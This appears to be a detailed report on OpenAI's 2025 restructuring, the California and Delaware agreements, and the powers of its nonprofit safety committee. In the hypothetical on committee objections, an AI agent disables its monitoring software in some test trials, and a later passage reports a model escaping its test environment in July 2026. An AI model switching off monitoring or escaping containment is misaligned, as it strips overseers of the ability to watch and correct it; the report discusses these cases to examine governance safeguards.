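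Outsiders also lobbied both offices. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to them since Altman's return. It considered the nonprofit a rubber stamp and wanted the states to dissolve it and give its wealth to other charities. On 12 December, Meta urged Bonta to stop the conversion. Meta had a commercial interest in slowing a rival, but its argument did not depend on that. It warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a charity's tax status until they began to make money.

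Musk, who by then owned the rival company xAI, was already suing OpenAI to block the plan. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that Jennings disclosed her review in a brief to the judge in his case. Musk welcomed her investigation but told the court that it came too late and could not protect his own interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). His lawyer also asked both states to let outside investors bid for the nonprofit's stake, NZ Herald reports. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman immediately rejected the offer.

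In April, Bonta's office refused to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to Anna Tong in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Bonta thus avoided putting the state's authority behind OpenAI's competitor and remained free to settle with OpenAI on his own terms.

Two larger campaigns reached the attorneys general that month. On 9 April more than 50 California organizations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, establish the full value of OpenAI's charitable assets and transfer those assets to nonprofits independent of the company. They modeled their request on the 1990s, when regulators required nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that converted to for-profit companies to fund independent foundations. Blue Cross of California, for example, gave two foundations more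 than $3 billion in stock.

*Not for Private Gain* followed about two weeks later and asked for almost the reverse. It argued that no amount of money would serve the mission as well as control over one of the world's leading AI companies, and it asked Bonta and Jennings to keep the nonprofit in charge. Both groups thought OpenAI was breaking its promises, but the petitioners saw the charity's main asset as wealth that could pay for public goods, while the former employees and their allies saw it as the ability to say no to a dangerous project.

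### Why OpenAI reversed course in May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and end the caps on investors' returns, but the nonprofit would appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them.

Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In OpenAI's announcement of the decision (OpenAI, 2025), Taylor wrote that the board had made it after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with both attorneys general. The accounts agree, but each side had a reason to give this explanation. Jennings could claim a success, and OpenAI still needed both officials' cooperation and did not want to credit Musk.

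An open investigation was not enough by itself to deter OpenAI. The company announced the December plan 11 weeks after Jennings began her review and three weeks after California's letter, so it evidently expected neither state to stop it. Over the next four months, either the states privately hardened their position or other pressure made their objections more dangerous to the company.

The petitioners filed less than a month before the reversal, and the signatories of the open letter wrote within two weeks of it. Neither group could block the plan, and both were trying to persuade the officials who could. OpenAI did what the signatories had requested but rejected the petitioners' main demand, to move the assets elsewhere. The open letter may have helped the attorneys general decide what to insist on, but they may already have been insisting on nonprofit control. In Not for Private Gain's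 *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the critics thanked the attorneys general and their staff, along with the signatories, the charities and the former employees.

Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, which Fortune (2025) openly disbelieved. There were reasons to doubt this. In March, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also had the states' case against Meta, had refused to block the restructuring immediately but had offered Musk an early trial. Musk's bid had also given OpenAI a reason to strengthen the nonprofit. In February, two months before the petitions, OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a hostile takeover, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the critics' statement.

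OpenAI's lawyers then used the reversal against Musk, arguing in their 15 May letter to Bonta that Musk's bid was irrelevant because control of the company was no longer changing hands. They also said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, although that had been the plan when the charities wrote their petition.

The attorneys general were probably the most important cause, but not the only one. A judge might decide that the restructuring did Musk no personal harm and that he had no right to sue, but Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* notes that Bonta and Jennings almost certainly had that right. Without them, OpenAI could have kept the December plan and risked a court fight with Musk. The board's records would be better evidence than any of these public statements, because they would show which threat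 the directors discussed when they changed their minds.

The reversal also left the nonprofit with less control than it had under the 2019 structure, when it managed the business directly and the subsidiary had agreed by contract to put the mission first. Under the May plan, the nonprofit would choose the directors. OpenAI's lawyers explained to Bonta that these directors had to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people affected by the company. In a second letter that month, Not for Private Gain warned that the plan would not by default create an enforceable duty to put the mission above all else. Jennings and Bonta negotiated over this and other issues for the next five months.

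### The letter of 5 September 2025

Both offices also had to judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price. Jennings hired independent lawyers and Moelis & Company, an investment bank, to analyze the transaction. Charity regulators rarely have to value a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's own advisers were not independent, since OpenAI wanted the deal.

The talks then widened beyond the restructuring. In the first week of September, Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and on 5 September they wrote to the company's board about ChatGPT, citing the suicide of Adam Raine and the murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

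Bonta and Jennings had both signed the August letter to the chatbot industry. Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), lawyers who follow the work of attorneys general, report that the two officials' own letter to OpenAI carried more weight because in it they reminded the company that its restructuring "is subject to review". Bonta and Jennings argued that OpenAI could not benefit humanity until it had adequate measures to avoid harming people. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

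OpenAI's founders had written about losing control of machines that might pursue goals their operators never intended. Bonta and Jennings applied the founders' mission to another kind of AI safety problem, a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. The mission's wording allows this, because benefiting all of humanity plainly includes benefiting the people who use the product. It is less clear that a court would have blocked the restructuring because of a product's defects. The attorneys general would have had to show that the new structure made such failures more likely, for example by giving directors a stronger reason to rush out new models.

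Their argument had an effect even without a win in court. Later that month, Bonta pointed out that his and Jennings's review of the restructuring gave OpenAI an incentive beyond user safety to change ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Before the end of the month, OpenAI launched the parental controls that both offices had helped inform.

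### What each side stood to lose

OpenAI's greatest weakness was that it had to restructure by a deadline to secure its full funding. In March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, in two payments. The first, $10 billion, was due in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, but only $10 billion if it did not. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion, half the total.

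PYMNTS reports that roughly $19 billion depended on the restructuring and that some of it would otherwise have turned into debt. Investors from the previous year's funding round could also ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. The company's lawyers told Bonta in May that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its unusual structure, and that the investments it had secured depended on changing that structure soon. In arguing for the restructuring, they also showed him how much a delay would hurt the company.

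Bonta and Jennings therefore did not need to win a lawsuit to influence the restructuring. When they wrote to the board in September, OpenAI had less than four months left to complete it, and a case this complex could easily have lasted years. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI expected to win might have cost it the full payment from SoftBank.

OpenAI had some leverage too. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* summarizes the newspaper's report that OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving if the state obstructed the restructuring. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to move. Leaving would have been slow and disruptive, and it would not have affected Jennings's power. It might not have ended Bonta's either, since OpenAI had accumulated its charitable assets while based in his state. But no California politician would want to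 be blamed for losing one of the world's most valuable startups, and the threat seems to have partly worked. When Bonta announced the agreement, he listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among his achievements, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The commitment benefits the state's economy but does little to advance OpenAI's mission of benefiting "all of humanity".

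Delaware also had an interest in a deal. Companies from across the country incorporate there because they consider its law predictable, and Axios noted in 2024 that the state had a reputation for regulating both companies and nonprofits lightly. A long fight with OpenAI might have worried other companies, but approving the first plan unchanged would have suggested that a Delaware charity's promises meant little. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) praised the agreement for reinforcing the state's position "at the forefront of corporate governance".

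Both attorneys general could also have lost in court. The health conversions of the 1990s were an imperfect precedent, because California had a statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities but no equivalent for AI companies. OpenAI could have disputed California's authority. From May on, it could also say that the nonprofit was keeping control, which made the deal much harder to portray as a theft of charitable assets. If a judge had let the transaction proceed, the states would have won no conditions.

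A complete victory for the critics might not have served the charity well either. It would have preserved the 2019 structure, with its profit caps and direct nonprofit control, but OpenAI argued that without more capital it would fall behind companies that had no duty to the public. This argument suited its investors, but it also had some force, because a nonprofit that controls a failing company has little influence over how AGI is built. The critics' best answer was that OpenAI could fulfill its mission without building AGI first, since it had promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to doing so, and to start assisting it.

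The nonprofit's financial stake is one rough measure of how the bargaining went. In January 2025 the press reported that the stake would be worth about $30 billion, which critics calculate was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. In October the nonprofit received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Part of the increase came from OpenAI's valuation, which had risen to about $500 billion, but the nonprofit's share had also grown. At the October valuation, the January percentages would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion. No one outside the talks can say how much of the increase was due to Jennings, Bonta and their advisers. The nonprofit also gave up its right to all profits above the caps, and OpenAI has never published the figures needed to value that right.

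### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI signed the California memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day. The critics count 20 requirements in the agreements, most importantly that the company's directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Jennings said she had pursued three aims throughout: putting the mission before profit, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting the nonprofit a fair deal in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

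Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the next day that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is unfair because the review had lasted more than a year, although both sides had a reason to finish before the end of 2025. Members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, later alleged that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta while seeking his approval, according to the Economic Security Project.

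The agreements also helped OpenAI in its dispute with Musk, whose lawsuit later went to trial. MLex's *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* reports that the company argued he was trying to "usurp" the authority of the two attorneys general. In May its lawyers had declined to discuss how far that authority extended. SoftBank completed its investment on 26 December with a payment of $22.5 billion.

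## The conditions on OpenAI and the authority of its safety committee

Under the agreements of October 2025, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release on safety grounds, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can monitor how the company governs itself. OpenAI does not need either state's approval for its models. The committee already had most of its power before the agreements. What was new was that OpenAI promised to keep that power in place and gave California a contract it can enforce in court.

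### Two documents with nearly the same terms

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract of 28 numbered clauses. Most are commitments by OpenAI about how it will run itself. In return, Bonta agrees in clause 22 not to object to the recapitalization, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on the condition that OpenAI accept similar commitments.

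According to a comparison by Not for Private Gain (2026), 19 of the California clauses have a counterpart in the Delaware statement. Only California obtained a clause on the charitable assets OpenAI holds in the state and a promise that OpenAI would keep both headquarters there. Most of the remaining clauses are standard contract terms. The Delaware Department of Justice chose eight commitments for its public summary, nearly all about control of the company and safety.

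### Control of the business

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, controls OpenAI Group through special shares called Class N. Under clause 2, the Foundation's board alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's 26% stake measures its ownership rather than its control, though Fortune (2026) describes it as having given up 74% of its control. Under clause 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of decision, such as changing its stated mission, selling the company or creating new shares that carry a vote on directors.

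Other investors share the Foundation's power to remove directors. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. In their 2025 statement on the restructuring, the critics at Not for Private Gain worried that investors could use this vote against directors who took the mission too seriously.

That would have been hard with the shareholdings listed in *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website. When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it, which is impossible without Microsoft. If the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. The Foundation's protection weakens if OpenAI sells new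 shares and the Foundation's percentage falls.

The Foundation's board could also give up control. Clause 2 leaves it free to relinquish the Class N shares, and its rights under clauses 2 and 7 last only while it holds them. Relinquishing them would presumably count as a change of control, so California would have 21 days' warning.

Clause 3 gives OpenAI Group the same mission as the Foundation, as worded in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. Specifying a document helps because OpenAI has described its mission in several ways. Fortune reports that the company changed the wording six times in nine annual tax filings and removed the last references to safety in the 2025 form. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

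In clause 4, OpenAI Group also adopts the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that is about to reach AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not for Private Gain noted that OpenAI left this promise out of OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the directors more firmly. The charter's wording also leaves room for argument about when a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify.

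### Safety decisions and shareholders' money

Under Clause 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This suspends, for those issues, the balance between profit and public purpose that a public benefit corporation's directors usually have to strike.

This rule is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate, so the company cannot change it without the Foundation's written approval. The rule also covers the Foundation's own wealth, since the Foundation is a shareholder. The Foundation also holds a warrant (a right to acquire more shares) that pays off if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not for Private Gain objected that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution. A director who voted for a release with the warrant in mind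 would be breaking the rule, but it would be hard for anyone else to know.

The rule has two weaknesses, and the easier one to fix is its unclear scope. The agreements say that the rule covers the safety committee's decisions but do not otherwise define "safety and security issues". Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying. OpenAI Group's directors could therefore argue that they may weigh profits when deciding whether to oppose a safety bill.

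The other weakness is that a director can use the mission to argue for taking a risk. Suppose a director believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI reaches AGI before a less careful company does. The director could vote to release a model whose safety is in doubt because the revenue would keep OpenAI ahead, and could honestly claim to have considered only the mission. The rule prevents directors from arguing that investors need a return, but they can still argue that OpenAI needs money to do good.

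OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, already makes some allowance for competition. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival.

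### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI's announcement. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

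OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company addressed safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having the same authority in a progress report for the Paris AI summit, but did not mention the full board. The committee therefore had this authority at least eight months before Bonta and Jennings reached their agreements.

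The wording of clause 11 reflects this history, since it states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation must also warn California before materially changing the committee's authority. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), an Associated Press interview, Kolter said that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had.

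Clause 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation. It also provides for a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This is stronger than a right to reverse decisions, because a model that needs the committee's approval stays unreleased until the committee acts, rather than going out unless the committee acts in time to stop it.

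It is unclear to what extent OpenAI Group must wait for the committee's approval before acting. Under the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, the company's leadership makes the decision and the board may reverse it "where necessary". Clause 9 provides for an approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". If that practice followed the framework, the committee may have less power than the word "approval" suggests.

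The contract and the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which defined the committee's authority, would settle the question. OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendments. It had published neither document by September 2026, according to Not for Private Gain, so the public cannot check the committee's rights, although Bonta's office can.

Under clause 10, the chair of the committee must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. As chair, Kolter can attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, but cannot vote. He also receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. But if managers keep a problem from that board, clause 10 does not entitle him to hear about it. He would have to rely on the committee's power under the framework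 to demand reports from OpenAI's leadership, and he would need some idea of what to ask for.

Kolter interprets the committee's remit broadly, telling O'Brien that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including AI agents that leak data, models that help people make biological weapons, and chatbots' effects on mental health. On this reading, the committee can act against both harm to users and loss of control. Kolter also said in the interview that the committee can "request" delays, a milder word than the memorandum's "require".

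### Teenagers, and the nonprofit's access to staff and models

When Bonta announced the agreement, he said his top priority "is, and always will be, protecting our kids", according to Claims Journal (2026). But clause 12, which covers children, is one of the weakest in the memorandum. In it, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", with no age limit, test, deadline or required feature. OpenAI had launched parental controls four weeks earlier, so it could argue that it was already complying.

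Clause 12 is binding, but it is so vague that a breach would be difficult to prove unless OpenAI dropped its protections altogether. The attorneys general who wrote to the industry that December asked for far more specific protections, but OpenAI had no legal duty to accept them. Clause 23 preserves each side's rights in any other case, so even without a stronger Clause 12, Bonta could still sue OpenAI under consumer protection law if ChatGPT harmed a child.

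Clause 13 requires OpenAI Group, through a separate services agreement, to give the Foundation the staff, research, AI models and other tools it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent, but it can insist on terms that preserve the value of its intellectual property.

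These rights could make the safety committee much more effective. The committee could borrow engineers to repeat a safety test, or obtain an early version of a model and let outside specialists examine it. But clause 13 only allows the Foundation to ask for help and does not require the Foundation to give the committee any. Borrowed engineers would also remain employees of OpenAI Group, and might hesitate to criticize a project their managers wanted to release.

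### The rights of the attorneys general

Bonta and Jennings obtained regular access to OpenAI's leaders. Under clause 18, senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and give the office timely information about its operations. The clause does not mention Kolter's committee, so Bonta would have to ask separately to speak to the people who review the models.

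Under clause 19, the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- an amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general cannot veto these changes, but he can use the notice period to ask a court to stop one. Three weeks is very little time to review a complicated transaction, since Jennings's review of the recapitalization took more than a year. Clause 20 helps because the three weeks do not start if the notice lacks material facts, and the office can demand more information.

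The list also does not expressly include an amendment deleting the rule on considering only the mission in safety decisions. Such an amendment would need the Foundation's approval and would contradict clause 8, but OpenAI could argue that it owed California no notice because the mission itself had not changed. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its own right more generally, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

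Clause 20 also lets the attorney general hire experts and charge the Foundation their reasonable costs, but only for changes that require the 21-day notice. Under this clause, Bonta could charge the Foundation for bankers to value a merger but not for computer scientists to examine a new model. The Foundation, a charity, would pay even though OpenAI Group would usually have the stronger commercial reason to want the transaction.

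Clause 24 may be the most useful legal term in the memorandum. In it, OpenAI agrees that San Francisco's Superior Court will resolve disputes about the memorandum. OpenAI had never conceded that California had authority over its restructuring, but if it breaks a promise in the memorandum, Bonta can sue under the contract without first having to establish that authority.

The memorandum has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having told him every material fact. If it had misled him, he could argue that his promise no longer applied. A judge would still be reluctant to reverse a transaction after investors had relied on it when putting in billions of dollars.

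### New powers and old ones

Almost every clause in the agreements improves on OpenAI's December 2024 plan, because that plan would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether. But compared with the structure that existed until October 2025, some clauses confirm old powers and others preserve only part of them.

| Subject | Before the recapitalization | Under the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | The committee could delay one | The same power in writing, even when a model meets OpenAI's thresholds |
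| Approving safety decisions | An unpublished practice | A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| Mission before profit | In all decisions | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Direct management of the business | Power to appoint and remove directors, and approval of major changes |
| Governing AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right |
| Public reports on the mission | No such duty | At least one a year from OpenAI Group |
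| Contact with attorneys general | When they asked for it | Regular meetings and advance notice of some changes |
| California's right to sue | Based on charity law, with its authority unsettled | Also based on a contract |

The third, fourth and fifth rows show the biggest losses. OpenAI once told the US Senate that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that Microsoft keeps some commercial rights until 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then.

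Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped lead the campaign against the restructuring, called this a "poignant loss" in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He still considered the agreements a significant win for safety compared with the first plan, which he called "flagrant misappropriation".

The attorneys general now have authority over less of OpenAI, but they may supervise it more closely than before. They could always have investigated the nonprofit, but for years they had little routine contact with it. Now they have specific promises to check and scheduled meetings at which to ask about them.

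### When the committee objects to a model

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell an AI agent that maintains companies' computer networks. Before release, the company's staff test the agent in the three areas for which the Preparedness Framework sets risk thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and the upper one, "Critical", if it could create a new kind of danger. The agent stays below "High" in all three areas, so the framework does not require extra safeguards.

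The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel appointed by OpenAI's leadership, which recommends release. Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision and approves the release. Under the framework, he could also have decided without the group, which cannot block him.

Suppose the safety committee finds in the test records that the agent switched off its monitoring software in 4 of 1,000 trials. This would be a warning sign for loss of control, but it would not breach any threshold, because the framework lists "Undermining Safeguards" only as a subject for further research, alongside long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself. The committee's right to disregard the thresholds is therefore most valuable for dangers that OpenAI has not yet learned to measure. It is just as useful against a chatbot that encourages delusions, since the framework has no threshold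 for that either.

The committee tells OpenAI Group to fix the problem and repeat the trials before selling the agent. Under clauses 9 and 11, Altman cannot overrule it. OpenAI Group's board cannot properly do so either, because the contract gives the committee the right of approval and the directors may not justify a release by pointing to lost sales.

The memorandum contains no appeal procedure, but the committee belongs to the Foundation's full board, and corporate boards can ordinarily change their committees' powers and members. The board would have to notify California before reducing the committee's authority, although clause 11 sets no minimum notice period. If it instead replaced members who opposed the release, it could argue that the committee's authority was unchanged and that it owed no notice.

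Kolter has some protection against this. The chair may not serve on OpenAI Group's board, and at the time of the recapitalization he was the only Foundation director not on it. To replace him as chair, the Foundation's board would have had to find someone new or move a colleague off the Group board. He could still be outvoted on his own committee, whose other three members served on both boards. If it decides by majority, he would need the support of at least two of them.

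Bonta might not learn about any of this for months. OpenAI does not have to tell him when the committee blocks a model, managers disagree with the committee or the board overrules it. If the board forced the release through the day after a quarterly meeting, the next scheduled one would be about three months away, and customers would already be using the agent. Kolter could alert Bonta sooner but has no duty to. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, he declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever stopped a release. Bonta could reduce the problem by asking at every meeting for a list of the committee's objections and OpenAI's response to each.

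If Bonta did find out, he could demand documents and testimony under charity law and ask the San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum, but he could not himself order OpenAI to withdraw the agent. Jennings could act for the nonprofit's beneficiaries in Delaware. The strength of their case would depend on how the release came about.

| What happened | What the attorney general would have to show |
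|---|---|
| OpenAI Group released the agent without the committee's approval | That the committee's approval right covered the release |
| The committee objected, then gave way under pressure | That its members considered money or something else besides the mission |
| The committee never objected | That its members acted carelessly or for commercial reasons, and did not simply misjudge the risk |

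The last two cases depend on what the committee's members were thinking, so written records would be important evidence. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require the committee to document its reasons at the time of each important decision, but the memorandum contains no such requirement. Without those records, an attorney general might have only the members' later recollections, and the members would have an incentive to say they had considered the mission.

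The example would be even harder if the danger arose before release. An agent can escape from a test environment while engineers are training it, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. The committee may oversee "model development and deployment", so it could demand better containment during testing. But the only drastic measure in clause 11 is halting a release. Unless the unpublished contract provides otherwise, OpenAI's staff might not need the committee's approval before beginning a dangerous test.

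### What the agreements leave out

A state veto over releases would have closed some of these gaps. But attorneys general employ lawyers and investigators, not the specialists needed to judge each new model, and a company that constantly updates its products would submit many. A state that approved a model might also find it awkward to sue over harm the model later caused. Bonta and Jennings could have asked for something more modest, such as immediate notice whenever OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection. That would have required no technical expertise, and they would have known when to look more closely.

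More seriously, the agreements do not guarantee the committee any researchers, budget or outside advisers, even though its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The agreements also set no standard of expertise. Kolter is well qualified, but the memorandum names him only as chair at the time of the recapitalization, and his successor could be someone who has never studied AI.

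Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be "words on paper". Calvin had little reason to flatter Kolter, since he had campaigned against the restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed him during its legal fight with Elon Musk.

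The memorandum also sets no penalty for breaking its terms. If OpenAI breaks a promise, California must ask a court for a remedy. A consent judgment like Meta's would have been stronger because it is a court order, and a judge can punish a company for disobeying it. But Bonta had not sued OpenAI, so there was no case to settle, and suing would have risked the delay that both sides wanted to avoid.

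California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act fills only part of this gap. It allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with the act. For details of who approves a release, the company refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, which gives the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI could therefore override the committee and break the memorandum without clearly violating the framework enforceable under the act.

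OpenAI presents the committee with material updates to the newer framework "for oversight". The company could remove much of the uncertainty by adding the committee's right of approval to that document. A violation could then lead to a fine as well as a contract dispute.

### Overlapping boards and "illusory" control

The most important objection to the agreements is that they leave the Foundation's directors largely overseeing themselves. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. If they dismissed that board for neglecting safety, most of them would lose their own seats on it. Not for Private Gain warned that the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" if these directors were loyal mainly to the company.

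OpenAI says on its website that it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make its mission and its commercial success advance together. This has some merit, because directors who serve on both boards know the business well and managers can't easily give the two boards different accounts. But the attorneys general insisted on a special rule for safety decisions because the mission and commercial success can conflict. A separate board would be more likely to notice such a conflict and object.

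Bonta and Jennings tried to reduce the problem in several ways. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in the duties they owe to each. The training seems a weak safeguard, partly because OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer helps provide it, and partly because directors who have trouble separating the two loyalties probably already understand the legal distinction.

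Clause 15 requires a majority of independent directors at OpenAI Group, but its board decides who counts as independent. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe service. Customers benefit from early access to better models, which makes them poorly suited to decide whether to delay one, even though they don't necessarily want OpenAI to take risks and might suffer from an unsafe model. The attorneys general could have set their own test of independence, for example by excluding anyone whose company does significant business with OpenAI.

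Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told the Associated Press that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Public Citizen's earlier *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, when Altman was dismissed and returned.

Weissman was right that formal control had failed its hardest test. His claim that there was no evidence was too strong even then, because the board tried to impose its judgment in 2023. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays. The board's attempt in 2023 failed because staff threatened to leave. A future committee that blocked an important product could face the same threat, and a contract with California would not stop researchers from resigning.

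Taylor answered such criticism by saying that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and now had a direct path to major resources. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public. Taylor relied on the directors to govern the company properly, while Bonta and Jennings were offering to act if the directors did not.

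Jennings's office also defended the agreement as an unusual achievement. Her spokesman, Mat Marshall, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* that the state does not often intervene at this level, and that when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, approved of using a public benefit corporation because its directors are allowed to put public goals ahead of profit. But Weissman objected that they may still choose not to.

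## How the conditions worked in their first year

OpenAI appointed a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board before the October 2026 deadline, keeping the promise that outsiders could check most easily. It is much harder to tell how the safety committee used its power. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and held back one model, but it presented all three as the company's own decisions. By early December, neither California nor Delaware had publicly enforced a condition.

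### The boards

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as intended, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop RLHF, the training method that attorneys general had blamed for making chatbots flatter users, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates advanced models, but will now stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there.

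Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes Christiano as joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. The difference matters because clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have someone besides Zico Kolter serve as a director of only the Foundation. Christiano's appointment met that deadline seven weeks early.

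The clause refers to "at least one current NFP director". Read strictly, it required someone who was already a director in October 2025 to leave OpenAI Group's board, which would have reduced the number of shared directors. Adding Christiano left that number unchanged. But "current" could also mean serving when the year ended, and even OpenAI's critics accept that his appointment satisfied the clause.

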